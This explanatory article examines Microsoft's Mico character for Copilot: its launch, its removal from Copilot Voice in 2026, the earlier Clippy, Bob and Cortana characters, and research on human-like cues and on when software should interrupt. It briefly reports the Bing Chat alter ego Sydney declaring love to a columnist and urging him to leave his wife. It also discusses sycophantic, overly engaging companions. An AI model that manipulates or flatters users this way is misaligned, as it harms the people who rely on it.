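# Microsoft's removal of the Mico character from Copilot Voice and its continuation in Learn Live

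## What happened to Mico, and the ideas needed to understand it

Mico is an animated character, a floating blob with a face, that Microsoft made for Copilot, its artificial intelligence (AI) assistant. Microsoft introduced it on October 23, 2025, according to The Star's *Microsoft hopes Mico succeeds where Clippy failed* (2025), and users saw it on screen while they talked with Copilot aloud. Less than ten months later, Microsoft announced that it was removing Mico from Copilot Voice, the mode for spoken conversation. The removal takes place in waves starting in August 2026, according to Microsoft's help page *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*. Users can still speak to Copilot and hear replies, and Mico remains in Learn Live, a voice tutoring mode that asks the learner questions instead of just supplying answers.

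### Copilot, its voice mode and its character

Until August 2026, Microsoft ran two separate Copilot apps. The consumer app was a general chatbot. Anyone with a personal Microsoft, Google or Apple account could type or speak a question to it, or have it make an image. The Microsoft 365 Copilot app connected the assistant to Word, Excel, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, and people could sign in with a work, school or personal account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, had passed 30 million paid seats, according to Herrera's (2026) Fortune article, *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*.

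The app merger puts both kinds of account into a single app. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps for Work, School and Personal Accounts* (2026) described the earlier split as one of the more confusing in Microsoft's AI range. According to Microsoft's guide to the update, people with work accounts get a new icon, a new name and minor layout changes, while users of the consumer app, which had included Mico, move to a different app and lose several features.

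A voice mode lets someone talk with a chatbot aloud. In the consumer app, according to Microsoft, the user presses a microphone icon and hears a greeting. The software then replies aloud to what the user says, in a voice the user chose earlier from a list. Pressing the icon again mutes the user, and a written transcript remains after the conversation ends. Copilot Voice dates from October 2024. According to TechRadar's *You can now talk to Microsoft Copilot Voice in 40 more languages*, it can handle a conversation of several turns, recognise interruptions and adjust its tone.

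Someone who switches from typing to speaking may be using different software. Microsoft says that, for work accounts, voice and text use different models (a model is the trained system that produces the replies). It also says that spoken answers may be shorter but are no less accurate.

Adding a character changes what the user sees but need not change the model that answers. Before Microsoft began testing a face for Copilot in July 2025, voice users saw only an abstract animation, according to Neowin's *Microsoft gives Copilot visual appearance with real-time expressions and emotions*. Two months later the company tried Copilot Portraits, a set of 40 stylised animated portraits that users could talk to. Microsoft's *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* promised the "same trusted Copilot intelligence" behind every one of them. The evidence about Mico is less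 direct but also suggests that the character was separate from the model. At launch, Microsoft called Mico an "optional visual presence", so users could switch it off and keep talking. The August 2026 change in effect switches it off for all Copilot Voice users.

The face could still affect the replies, though. Some process has to choose a smile or a frown to fit the conversation, and if the model that writes the replies also had to do this, the extra work might affect its wording. A designer might also instruct the model to write in a jollier style to suit the drawing. The merger changed other things at the same time, and Microsoft warns that some aspects of the voice experience may evolve. If a user finds Copilot colder after the update, the cause could be the missing face or a change in the replies. Telling them apart would take a comparison in which only the face changed.

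### Timeline

- October 2024: Microsoft launches Copilot Voice.
- July 2025: Microsoft tests Copilot Appearance, an animated blob with a face, for voice conversations.
- September 2025: Microsoft offers Copilot Portraits to a limited set of users in Canada, the UK and the US.
- October 23, 2025: Microsoft introduces Mico and Learn Live, both at first in the US only.
- March 2026: Microsoft hands oversight of Copilot to Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, and narrows the role of Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, to building models, as the technology news site GeekWire reported.
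- August 13, 2026: Microsoft announces the app merger and Mico's removal from Copilot Voice.
- August 18, 2026: Microsoft begins updating accounts. The schedule in Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* has mobile and web apps first, then Windows and Mac from mid-September.
- September 25, 2026: Microsoft unveils a redesigned Copilot app aimed at business customers, according to Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*.

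### Four kinds of human-like cue

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. For example, someone might believe that a printer is jamming out of spite. Engadget's *Mico, Microsoft's weird lil' AI guy, has been demoted* uses the word a little differently when it describes Mico as an "anthropomorphized face" for Copilot's voice conversations. Strictly, the person looking at the face does the attributing, and the face is a human-like cue, a feature that invites the attribution. The distinction matters because Microsoft controls the cues but has much less control over whether a user sees a neat piece of animation or feels understood.

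Human-like cues come in four kinds. Visual cues include a face and its movements. Vocal cues are in the sound of speech, such as its tone, pace and pauses. Verbal cues are in the wording, especially the first person ("I think") and expressions of feeling ("I'm so sorry"). Relational cues suggest a continuing acquaintance, such as when the software has a name or uses stored facts about the user.

A product can have any of these without the rest. In early 2023, testers of Bing Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, encountered an alter ego called Sydney. According to GeekWire, its messages to Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, included a declaration of love and advice to leave his wife. The messages were typed, so verbal cues were enough to make the exchange famous without a face or voice.

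An invented example shows how the four kinds work together in Copilot. Suppose a woman opens Copilot Voice one evening in the spring of 2026 and says that her manager harshly criticized her report in front of the whole team. Microsoft intended Copilot Voice for this sort of use. A forum tutorial, *Change voice for Copilot on web, Windows 11 and Windows 10*, contains what appears to be the company's own pitch for the feature, which includes the chance to "vent at the end of a tough day".

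Mico's expression falls before the user has finished her sentence. Andreou told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by The Durango Herald, "When you talk about something sad, you can see Mico's face change." A spoken reply normally has to wait until the user stops, but a face can react while the user is still talking, as a human listener does by nodding or wincing. When Microsoft tested Copilot's first face, it called the addition "non-verbal communication."

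Copilot then replies after a short pause, in a softer and slower voice than it would use for a weather forecast. The pause and the voice are the vocal cues. It might say, "I'm sorry. That sounds humiliating, and I'd be upset too." The verbal cues here are the first person and the claim to a feeling. If she opened the transcript the next morning, she would still find them there, without the voice or the face. Microsoft had stated an aim for the verbal cues as well, that Copilot should be "empathetic and supportive, not sycophantic".

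Finally, Copilot asks whether this was the report she had been working on all month. Copilot can ask this because Microsoft added long-term memory in the same October 2025 release that introduced Mico. The software stores facts that the user mentions and retrieves them in later conversations, and the user can edit or delete them. Such a question needs no drawing, but it may well suggest more strongly than the drooping face that someone has been paying attention.

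If the same evening took place after her account had updated, she would no longer see Mico's expression fall while she was still speaking. Microsoft has not announced that it is removing the soft voice, the sympathetic wording or the memory of her report. She would lose a few relational cues, since Mico had its own name and she may have chosen its colours, but the assistant is still called Copilot and she keeps her chat history. Removing Mico therefore took away nearly all of one kind of cue and left the other three mostly unchanged.

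Relational cues may even be increasing. The redesigned app of September 2026 includes Autopilot, which lets office workers hand over tasks such as chasing deadlines and preparing material for meetings. Herrera reports that users can give their Autopilot agent a name and a role. Microsoft was offering this option about a month after it began removing Mico from its consumer app.

### Liking, helping and misjudging

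People arguing about characters like Mico tend to confuse three questions that need different evidence: whether people like the character, whether it helps them do something, and whether it leads them to misjudge the software.

Liking is the easiest to measure, because a company can ask users for a rating, or count how many leave the character switched on and how often they come back. Most of what Microsoft promised for Mico in October 2025 was about liking. It said voice conversations would "feel more natural" and the experience would be friendly and engaging.

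Testing whether a character helps requires a task and a comparison. For example, two groups of learners study the same material, one with the character and one without, and then take the same test. It's fairly clear what to measure for tutoring, but less so for the woman with the bad day. She might want to feel better that night or to handle her manager well the next morning, and a sympathetic face could help with one but not the other.

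Misjudgement is a gap between what the user believes about the software and what is true of it. She might believe that the software is sorry for her. She might rely on advice about employment law because it came with a concerned expression, though the expression has no bearing on whether the advice is correct. Microsoft took some precautions with Copilot Portraits, restricting them to adults, capping the time per session and per day, and displaying clear indicators that the user was dealing with AI. Such indicators guard against the crudest error, mistaking the software for a person, which hardly anyone would do with a coloured blob like Mico. They do much less for a user who knows she is talking to a machine and still trusts it too much.

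Almost any combination of answers is possible. A student may enjoy Mico, learn nothing extra from it and have an accurate idea of what it is. Another may find it irritating but score higher with it on the screen. Liking is a problem when it comes from misjudging what the character is. If the woman enjoys her evening conversations because she thinks Copilot cares about her, her five-star rating results from that mistake, and a company that looked only at ratings would count her case as a success.

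The measures that Microsoft lists for voice chat on work accounts show how easily that could happen. The company tracks usage, engagement rate and abandonment rate, and it tests the model's output for relevance and for hallucination, meaning invented statements presented as fact. Usage figures partly reflect whether people like voice chat, and perhaps a little whether it helps them, since people also return to things that are useful. The output tests measure how often the model is wrong, but they can't measure how often users believe its errors, because no user takes part in them. If Microsoft had judged Mico by these measures alone, it would have learned a fair amount about the character's popularity but almost nothing about whether the face made people trust Copilot more than they should.

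## Microsoft's earlier characters: Bob, Clippy and Cortana

Mico was the latest in a line of characters that began in March 1995 with Microsoft Bob, a program that turned the computer screen into a cartoon house. Users clicked a wall calendar to make an appointment or a pen to write a letter, guided by a yellow dog named Rover. At the time, many people took evening classes to learn to use a computer, and Microsoft wanted Bob to make home computers less intimidating. The program could do a fair amount. In Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, Steven Sinofsky, who later worked on Clippy, recalls that Bob kept a list of airlines and their addresses so that users could easily send a complaint about lost luggage.

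Reviewers found Bob's house childish and its characters tiresome, and the program needed a more powerful computer than most households owned. It sold about 58,000 copies, when Microsoft had expected millions. The company gave up on it after a year, according to Axios' *Microsoft bets on friendlier AI companion called Mico*. Bob had so many problems that its failure is weak evidence about whether people objected to a talking dog. Microsoft evidently didn't think they did, because it later brought the dog, Rover, back to help with file searches in Windows XP.

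### Good manners towards computers

Bob's designers drew on the work of Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, Stanford researchers who argued that people apply social rules to computers. Nass and Reeves usually took a known finding about how people treat each other and repeated the experiment with a computer in place of one of the people.

One such finding concerns politeness. Students speak more kindly of a class when their teacher asks about it than when somebody else does. Nass and his colleagues had 30 participants do a task with a text-only computer, and then asked them how well it had performed. Some answered on the same computer, some on an identical one, and some on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it more highly than the others did, and their ratings varied less. A second study, with 30 participants and computers that used a voice, had the same result.

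Both studies found the effect without using a face, which makes them awkward evidence for drawing one. The software designer Alan Cooper called Clippy the product of a "tragic misunderstanding" of this research. In his view, people already deal with the computer socially, so a character is a third party who gets in the way. The politeness experiment removes one reason to think a face is necessary, but it can't show whether Cooper is right, because it didn't compare a computer that had a face with one that didn't.

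The effect may also have faded. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original study and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. Heyselaar suggests that Nass and Reeves's theory, "computers are social actors" (CASA), may hold only while a technology is new. The theory should then still apply to chatbots, and *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that it does, partly because chatbots give stronger social cues than a desktop computer can, but it does not test this. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites research in which people's politeness towards AI declined over an interaction, faster than it does between humans.

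### What Clippy did

Nass and Reeves also advised the team that built the Office Assistant, which Microsoft released with Office 97. Its default character was a paperclip officially called Clippit but better known as Clippy. Users could choose another character, such as a dog, a cat or a caricature of Einstein.

Microsoft built the Assistant because Office had grown so complicated that customers wrote in to ask for features it already had. When they got stuck, they usually asked the colleague who knew the software best. According to *Hardcore Software*, the team wanted the product to offer the same kind of help. A user could type a question in ordinary language, which was unusual for the time, or click on the character for help with whatever they had just been doing. In *More about learning from the past*, a 2005 Microsoft blog post, Sinofsky gives the example of someone who clicks Print,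 cancels, and clicks Print again. If that person then clicked on the Assistant, it would suggest help with printing.

Users had to start both of these functions themselves, but the one that made Clippy notorious started on its own. When someone began a Word document by typing "Dear" and a name and pressing return, the character appeared, said that they seemed to be writing a letter, and offered to help. Accepting the offer opened a complicated series of forms with options that most people never used. Sinofsky now regards this trigger as the team's central mistake.

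The team began trials in early 1994, ran them in several countries, and heard more praise than most people would now expect. Trial participants may have been more favorable than later users because they saw the letter offer only once or twice, while office workers saw it with every letter. Bill Gates had foreseen the problem when the team demonstrated the idea. He acted out a user who clicks through one prompt after another until he just wants "the clown" to get out of the way.

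Microsoft switched the Assistant off by default in Office XP, released in 2001, and advertised the change with cartoons about an unemployed Clippy. It removed the feature from Office 2007. In his 2005 post, Sinofsky had written that Microsoft still received letters from people who loved "the little guy".

### Lumiere, and what Office left out

Researchers at Microsoft had been working on a more careful way to decide when to interrupt. In 1993, Eric Horvitz and his colleagues started Lumiere, a project to infer users' goals from their actions. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013), a paper first presented in 1998, describes how they began by studying human helpers. The researchers gave volunteers tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system would offer advice. The advice actually came from experts in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen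 but didn't know what the tasks were.

The experts could work out what people were doing, but they were often unsure, and wrong guesses led to bad advice. Volunteers took that advice seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed correctly, and gave more of the same advice. With practice, the experts became more cautious.

The researchers used these sessions to collect clues that someone might need help, such as a search through several menus, a sudden pause, or a command that the user immediately undoes. No single clue is reliable, since a person may pause because they're stuck or because the phone has rung. Lumiere combined the clues in a Bayesian network, a map of how causes and effects depend on one another, with probabilities attached. It started with an estimate of how likely the user was to need help, raised it after clues that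 are more common among people who need help, and lowered it after clues that are more common among people who don't. A pause right after a menu search therefore counted for more than a pause alone, and older clues gradually counted for less.

In a prototype for Excel, a small window with suggestions opened once the estimate passed a threshold. Horvitz explains in *Lumiere Project* that the window didn't take over the keyboard, and that it disappeared with a short apology if the user ignored it. A slider in the window, marked "bother me less" at one end and "bother me more" at the other, let the user move the threshold.

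The Office Assistant used only part of this. Its models were shallower but covered thousands of possible goals in each program, compared with about 40 problems in the Excel prototype. It kept no lasting record of the user, so it did not adjust for skill. It considered only a few recent actions, and ignored even those when the user typed a question. Above all, Office left out Lumiere's method of deciding when to step in. Users saw the results of the Bayesian inference only if they asked for help, while a fairly simple set of rules made the character appear with tips. Horvitz writes that his team worried as soon as they heard of this plan, because they expected the tips to distract people.

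Sinofsky doesn't accept that using more of the research would have saved the product. He thinks the technique wasn't good enough at the time, because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. Both men have reputations to defend. The letter offer is poor evidence against Lumiere, because a fixed rule triggered it. But nobody had shown that a method built for 40 problems would work on thousands, and even Lumiere's human experts had found the guessing hard.

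### When an interruption is worth it

Lumiere's threshold follows the principle that software should offer help when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm of interrupting. In his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz derives this principle from four possible outcomes: the software acts or does nothing, and the user wants the help or doesn't.

Let B be how much a user who wants help gains from the offer, compared with getting no offer. Let C be how much the same offer costs a user who doesn't want it, and let p be the probability that the user wants it. The expected benefit is p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so the software should make the offer when

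p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The threshold for offering help depends heavily on C, the harm done by unwanted help. Suppose wanted help is worth 10. If C is 5, the threshold is 5/15, or 1/3. If C is 40, perhaps because the user is concentrating on a difficult paragraph, the threshold rises to 40/50, or 0.8. If the software estimates a 50% chance that help is welcome, an offer gains 2.5 on average in the first case and loses 15 in the second, so the software should offer help only in the first case, even though the evidence about the user is the same in both. Horvitz makes the same point about attention, and adds that a bigger screen can lower C because a window is then less likely to cover the user's work.

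Clippy's letter offer fails this test. The guess that the user was writing a letter was probably correct most of the time, but p is the probability that the user *wants help*, and many people who type "Dear" already know how to write a letter. Better letter recognition could therefore leave the offer just as annoying.

The software should also learn from refusals. Suppose, again for illustration, that it estimates p as (accepted offers + 1) / (total offers + 2). The estimate starts at 1/2, then falls to 1/3 after one refusal and 1/4 after two. With C at 5, the software would stop after the first refusal, because the expected benefit of another offer would no longer exceed the expected harm. Nass writes in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that Clippy kept making the offer however often the user rejected it.

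Horvitz did not object to characters themselves. His 1999 paper describes LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to add meetings to the calendar. It could use ordinary windows or an animated character with a voice, and either way, it estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. If the user was too busy to answer, the character waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

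### Was it the paperclip or the pestering?

Office would still have broken Horvitz's rule if it had interrupted just as often without a paperclip, but people might also have disliked the paperclip itself. Luke Swartz investigated both possibilities in an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, which combined a review of theory with interviews and an experiment. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz interviewed Word users, and the experiment compared different on-screen agents to find out whether Clippy had failed in its execution or as a concept.

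Swartz called Clippy "almost a textbook case of what not to do" and identified its unrequested offer to help write letters as its main fault. He recommended that an on-screen helper should leave users feeling in control and follow ordinary etiquette. Users' reactions depended on the helper's behaviour, but also on whether it looked like a character and what label they had for it, whether the software supplied that label or they made it up. Some of the people he studied found Clippy useful or entertaining.

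Swartz also found that people were confused about what Clippy was. *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes a passage from the thesis in which beginners, whom the Assistant was supposed to help, weren't sure what it was for. More experienced users blamed it for things Word did by itself, such as automatic formatting. Some of the anger at Clippy may therefore have been anger at Word, directed at Clippy because it had a face.

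If Clippy's behaviour was the main problem, changing it while keeping the paperclip should help. Nass tried this after Microsoft asked him in 1998 to show that Clippy could be improved. His version asked users whether its advice had been helpful. If they clicked "no", it said, "That gets me really angry!", and opened an email of complaint to Microsoft. Nass showed this to 25 users and reports that virtually all of them loved it, though he had changed neither the drawing nor the quality of the advice. However, the demonstration had no comparison group and measured only whether users liked the character, and some might have tired of the joke with repeated use.

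Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko ran a more careful experiment, reported in *Be Quiet?*, with 49 students who had to edit a document in an unfamiliar program. One group had a printed manual. Another had an animated human face that answered spoken questions, and a third had the same face, which also made unrequested suggestions. As in the Lumiere study, a hidden person chose the words, this time under strict rules. The face could suggest each command only once, and only if the student hadn't already used it or asked about it.

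Of the 15 students who received these suggestions, 12 reacted favourably, and several praised the timing. All the students who worked with the face knew Clippy, and their opinions of it were decidedly negative. Among the 18 whose face only answered questions, four liked the idea of unrequested suggestions. The researchers suspect that bad experiences with Clippy had put the others off. Students took about 14.5 minutes on average with either version of the face and 13.4 minutes with the manual, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups remembered similar numbers of commands afterwards.

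This is good evidence that people don't mind an interruption from a face if the advice is relevant and not repetitive. It isn't a direct test of Clippy, because the face, the task and the advice all differed from Office's. A human also judged when to interrupt, which software of the time couldn't do well.

There is less evidence about looks, and it is less consistent. Catrambone, Stasko and Xiao (2002) compared a lifelike character with a simpler, icon-like one and found that appearance had little effect on people's opinions, while the task they were doing had a large effect. In the later experiment, though, three students wanted the face removed, and four of those who disliked Clippy preferred the Office cat or dog. Xiao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Rickenberg and Reeves in which people were more anxious and made more mistakes when an on-screen character monitored them than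 when it ignored them. Clippy's behaviour was probably a bigger problem than its looks, but people can evidently dislike a face that seems to be watching them even if it never interrupts.

### Cortana, a name and a voice

Cortana, Microsoft's next major assistant, arrived on Windows Phone in 2014 and on Windows 10 the following year. Users could ask it aloud to set a reminder or search the web. According to GeekWire, Microsoft took the name from an AI in the Halo video games and hired the same actress to voice it. Cortana had much less of a face than the earlier characters and usually appeared on screen as an animated circle. It did have some personality, and one of its replies when users asked its opinion of Clippy was "He taught me how important it is to listen."

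Microsoft retired the standalone Cortana app in 2023 and replaced it with Copilot, so the decision is weak evidence of whether people liked Cortana's manner. But Cortana is the closest precedent for what Copilot Voice became in August 2026, an assistant with a name and a voice but no face. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users taught it to post racist messages, and Sydney, the Bing Chat alter ego of 2023, failed because of their behavior, not because of a drawn character.

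### Which of these faults could Mico share?

Clippy's worst fault was that it interrupted people while they were writing letters. Mico could not do this, because it appeared only when a user started a voice conversation. Users who disliked Mico could also switch it off.

However, a user who asks for a conversation may not have asked for a face. Each of Mico's expressions depended on a guess about the user, and Horvitz's rule applies to such guesses too. Suppose a man tells Copilot about his disastrous holiday as a funny story, and Mico looks sad. The mistake would bother him less than an interruption, but it could recur many times in one conversation. Copilot's long-term memory might help a little, though it could store the fact that he went to Portugal without recording that he doesn't want sympathy. He might also feel watched, since Mico reacted while users were still speaking.

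Users could also blame Mico for problems in the rest of the software. They would be looking at Mico when Copilot gave a wrong answer, much as Word users had Clippy in front of them when their paragraphs changed format.

People might reasonably have wondered what Mico was for. Clippy was meant to help people find features in Office, although its purpose confused beginners. In an ordinary voice conversation, Copilot could answer questions with or without Mico.

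## Mico at its launch in October 2025

Many people find it awkward to talk to a computer, and Microsoft hoped that Mico's face would help, according to Windows Central's *Meet the new face of Copilot*. The company also had a commercial reason to want more people talking to their computers. It was advertising Windows 11 machines on television as "the computer you can talk to", a decade after it had tried to get people to talk to Cortana, The Verge's Warren reported in *Meet Mico, Microsoft’s AI version of Clippy*.

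### Two experiments with a face

Mico grew out of Copilot Appearance, a test that Microsoft began in July 2025 with a small group of users in the US, the UK and Canada. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft revives Clippy as an AI blob in a new Copilot Appearance*, testers turned on "Appearance" in the voice mode settings. They then saw a blob that smiled and nodded during the conversation. Thurrott's *Copilot Appearance Gives Real-time Expressions to Microsoft’s AI Assistant* reported that Microsoft suggested using it to brainstorm, seek advice or "just mess around".

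The headline of Windows Central's *The next time you look at Microsoft Copilot, it may look back* included the reaction "Who asked for this?" Thurrott (2025) described Copilot Portraits, the second test, as a response to people who wanted something to look at during voice chats. The 40 portraits looked much more like people than the blob did. Microsoft suggested using them to practise for a job interview, where a human face is clearly useful, but stressed that they were deliberately not photorealistic. When Suleyman announced them on September 29, he called them a prototype to help the company learn "how people feel talking to an AI".

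Microsoft launched Mico 24 days later. That left little time to learn from the portraits, so the company had probably chosen the blob before it knew how people felt about them.

Suleyman wanted to give Copilot more than a face. In July he had said that it would have "a kind of permanent identity", with a room to live in, and that it would age. He spoke of "digital patina", meaning that the assistant would gain character through use, as a leather bag or a wooden table does, according to iPhone in Canada's *Microsoft’s Copilot AI Assistant Gets Aging Digital Avatars* (2025). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had seemed less keen on human-like software. The Decoder recalled that he had said in 2024, "I don't like anthropomorphizing AI", and had described AI as a tool.

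Before the launch, Microsoft had already used the name Mico for an agent in GroupMe, its group messaging app. Microsoft described that agent as "proactive, socially aware" and said it joined a group's conversation without waiting for a command, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft teases yet another AI announcement for later this week*. Joining in unprompted was a bold design given the company's history with Clippy, and Microsoft did not carry it over to Copilot Voice.

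### What came with Mico

Mico was one of 12 features in the Copilot Fall Release, which GeekWire described as probably the largest Copilot update yet from Suleyman's group. Other features let up to 32 people share one chat, linked Copilot to services such as Gmail and Google Drive, and based its health answers on sources such as Harvard Health. With the user's permission, Copilot could also read the open tabs in Microsoft's Edge browser and book a hotel. According to Axios, Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had until then kept Copilot focused on productivity and left friendliness to ChatGPT.

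Microsoft launched many Copilot features on the same day, and reporters sometimes credited Mico, a drawing that accompanied Copilot's replies, with things that other features did. Axios wrote that Mico "challenges assumptions with care" and "adapts to your vibe", but Microsoft's announcement uses those phrases to describe "real talk", a separate conversation style for signed-in adults in which Copilot disagrees with the user more readily.

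Microsoft also listed memory as a feature of Copilot, with its own controls, so it would presumably have kept working for someone who switched Mico off. Warren reported that Mico would rely on this new memory to bring up facts about the user and their work. Users could ask Copilot to remember that they were training for a marathon, for example. Ella Steckler, a Microsoft product manager whom Jacobs quotes in *Microsoft revives Clippy with Copilot's "Mico"*, called memory "absolutely essential" for a companion and said Copilot could also pick up details without being asked.

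### What users saw and could change

The Associated Press described Mico as "a floating cartoon face shaped like a blob or flame" in a report carried by Newsday (2025). It bounced, spun, stretched into other shapes and changed colour as the conversation went on. In study mode it wore glasses. Users could also change its colour with a shuffle button or by saying something like "turn forest green", according to *Mico*, Zuo's post on the product-listing site Product Hunt.

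Users chose Copilot's voice from a separate list of eight, so they could give the same face quite different voices. The voices had names such as Birch, Canyon and Meadow, which had little to do with how they sounded, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft Mico*.

Mico temporarily turned into Clippy, the paperclip, when users tapped it many times in quick succession. Jacob Andreou, who then ran product and growth at Microsoft AI, hinted at the joke in his interview with Warren and added, "We all live in Clippy's shadow in some sense."

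Reports disagreed about whether users had to turn Mico on. Windows Central wrote that they did. Warren, who had interviewed Andreou, wrote that Microsoft was turning it on by default in voice mode, and Jacobs wrote the same of US users. Warren is more likely to be right, because the Associated Press described Mico as easy to shut off, which suggests that it was on by default. Windows Central may have based its claim on the July test, in which users did have to turn Mico on.

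Mico was on by default, which affects what Microsoft could have learned from its own usage figures. If, hypothetically, 80% of voice users had Mico on their screens, that group would include people who adored it, people who barely looked at the screen, and people who had never opened the settings. The 20% who had turned it off would be more informative, because they had to act. If Mico had been off by default, the users who had it would be the more informative group, because they would all have chosen it.

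### How did the software choose an expression?

Microsoft published little about how this worked. According to The Decoder, the company said it had built the July prototype on its synthetic speech technology, which turns text into spoken words. That could explain how a face moves in time with Copilot's voice, but neither that technology nor Microsoft's launch announcement explains how the face could look sad while the user was talking.

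Sources also differ on what the face responded to. In July, iPhone in Canada wrote that the expressions matched the tone of Copilot's replies, while Windows Central wrote that they depended on the topic. In October, Andreou told The Verge that Mico "reacts as you speak to it" and that its expression changed "almost immediately" when someone mentioned something sad. All three could be true if the software used one method while the user spoke and another while Copilot replied.

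Andreou's description doesn't make clear whether Mico's expressions depended on the user's words or on the sound of the user's voice. If a user said "Well, I got the job" in a flat, miserable voice, a program that used only a transcript would probably make Mico smile, while one that analysed the sound might make it look concerned. The description does seem to rule out expressions based only on Copilot's reply, because those could not change until the software had at least begun to compose one.

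People who talk to Copilot expect it to process their words, but they may not expect it to infer their mood from how they sound, and they might object to that even if they were happy with Mico's face. In its announcement, Microsoft didn't list the expressions Mico could make or say how often it made the wrong one, so outsiders can't tell whether its expressions were usually appropriate.

### Where Mico was available

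At launch, Mico was available only in the United States. Some reports mistakenly added Britain and Canada, an error that came from a draft of Microsoft's blog post. Warren's article in The Verge originally listed all three countries too. The Verge corrected it the same day, but Engadget's *Mico is Microsoft's Clippy for the AI age* had already cited The Verge for the longer list.

The final version of Microsoft's post could still mislead a quick reader. Microsoft wrote in the main text that the updates were live in the US and would reach the UK, Canada and other countries within weeks, but a footnote limited Mico to the US. British and Canadian testers had also seen the July blob, so some people there had good reason to think they already had Mico.

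Mico reached Britain and Canada on December 4, 2025, six weeks after the American launch, according to a post by Microsoft's Copilot account relayed in Blockchain.News' *Microsoft Copilot Launches Mico AI Voice Companion in UK and Canada* (2025). It was certainly available there by December 16, when Microsoft announced "Eggnog Mode" for all three countries. Users could tap a snowman icon to see Mico in a Santa hat beside a virtual fire, as The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft Copilot introduces Mico in Eggnog Mode* (2025) reported.

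### Microsoft's case for a companion

Microsoft called Copilot an "AI companion". Suleyman wrote in the launch announcement that "we're not chasing engagement or optimizing for screen time", and that the aim was AI that "gets you back to your life". He promised that Copilot would be "empathetic and supportive, not sycophantic", and that it would sometimes push back. A sycophantic chatbot flatters users or agrees with them even when its information suggests they are wrong.

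Andreou told the Associated Press that flattery may make users respond more favourably for a while, but "it's actually not moving that person closer to their goals." He also placed Mico between two approaches at other companies, some of which avoided giving their AI any body while others were building AI girlfriends, and said neither appealed to Microsoft.

He had reason to be careful at the time. A month earlier, the US Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the harm that companion chatbots might do to children and teenagers. The commission did not question Microsoft, but Microsoft sells software to schools and so has many young users. Families of teenage boys who had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots were suing OpenAI and Character.AI.

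The Associated Press thought Microsoft had less incentive than its rivals to make a companion overly engaging, because it depends much less on advertising and so earns less from each extra minute of attention. This is a fair point, but Microsoft had other reasons to want people to return. Copilot was competing for consumers with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Alexa and Siri, and a company benefits when people get into the habit of talking to its assistant, even without advertisements. TechRadar wrote about the July test that Microsoft hoped a face would lead people to use Copilot regularly, not just for occasional questions.

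Some of Microsoft's own language also fit less neatly with its promise about screen time. It hoped the portraits would make Copilot "even more engaging", and it described Mico as "friendly and engaging". This is consistent with the promise if "engaging" means pleasant rather than heavily used, but people usually spend more time with things they find pleasant. Distinguishing a good companion from one that only keeps people using it would require data on what they got done, such as whether someone who talked through a difficult email then sent it. The announcement said Microsoft was working on ways to measure AI's "social intelligence", including how it improves group chats, but gave no results.

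Mico was difficult to combine with the promise not to flatter, because a face that follows the user's mood tends to look like agreement until Copilot replies. Andreou said that Mico would "dance around" as it "gets excited with you". If a man excitedly told Copilot that he would put his savings into a friend's restaurant, he might see several seconds of apparent enthusiasm before Copilot raised sensible doubts. Microsoft could have avoided this by making Mico look attentive instead of delighted, and perhaps in such cases it did.

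Andreou told The Verge that users would stop noticing the technology and "build this connection" with a "cute orb". Suleyman's announcement, published the same day, promised AI that "deepens human connection", which means connection between people rather than with the orb. One might lead to the other if, for example, a shy person rehearsed a hard conversation with the orb and then had it with their sister. But they might also find the rehearsal enough and not have the conversation with her.

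### What an outside expert and the first reviewers thought

The only outside expert the Associated Press quoted was Bryan Reimer, a research scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who co-wrote the book *How to Make AI Useful*. He said of Clippy, "Microsoft pushed it, we resisted it and they got rid of it", but thought people were now much more ready for such things.

Reimer said that people who write software with advanced AI tools may prefer AI to act like a machine because they know that it is one, while people who are less trusting of machines would get more support from technology that "feels a little more like a human". This supports offering Mico to some users more than it supports showing it to everybody by default. The argument also assumes that distrustful users ought to trust Copilot more, which depends on why they distrust it. If someone is wary because chatbots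 invent facts, a friendly face could make them more comfortable without making Copilot's answers more accurate.

Reviewers mostly responded to the idea of Mico. Engadget presented a video of Mico silently turning and changing colour as "the most exciting 39 seconds of your day". Office Watch compared Mico to a stress ball and called it the work of a committee with no idea whom it was designing for, but conceded that, unlike Clippy, it was easy to ignore. Windows Central thought Mico would make Copilot feel more natural to talk to. BetaNews' *Microsoft reincarnates Clippy for the AI age with Copilot Mico* said it looked like a determined attempt to make a character that people would love rather than ridicule.

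Neither Engadget nor Office Watch described a conversation with Mico, so their verdicts are little evidence of whether the face was pleasant to talk to after a week. The praise was no better supported. The Tech Outlook reported in December that users were "gushing" over Mico's eggnog costume, but the only post it reproduced was from Microsoft.

### Suleyman's essay on seemingly conscious AI

On August 19, 2025, two months before the launch, Suleyman published an essay on his personal website that set a standard for judging characters like Mico. Its slogan was "We must build AI for people; not to be a person." He wrote that he had been thinking about the subject since he worked on Pi, the emotionally attentive chatbot of his earlier company, Inflection.

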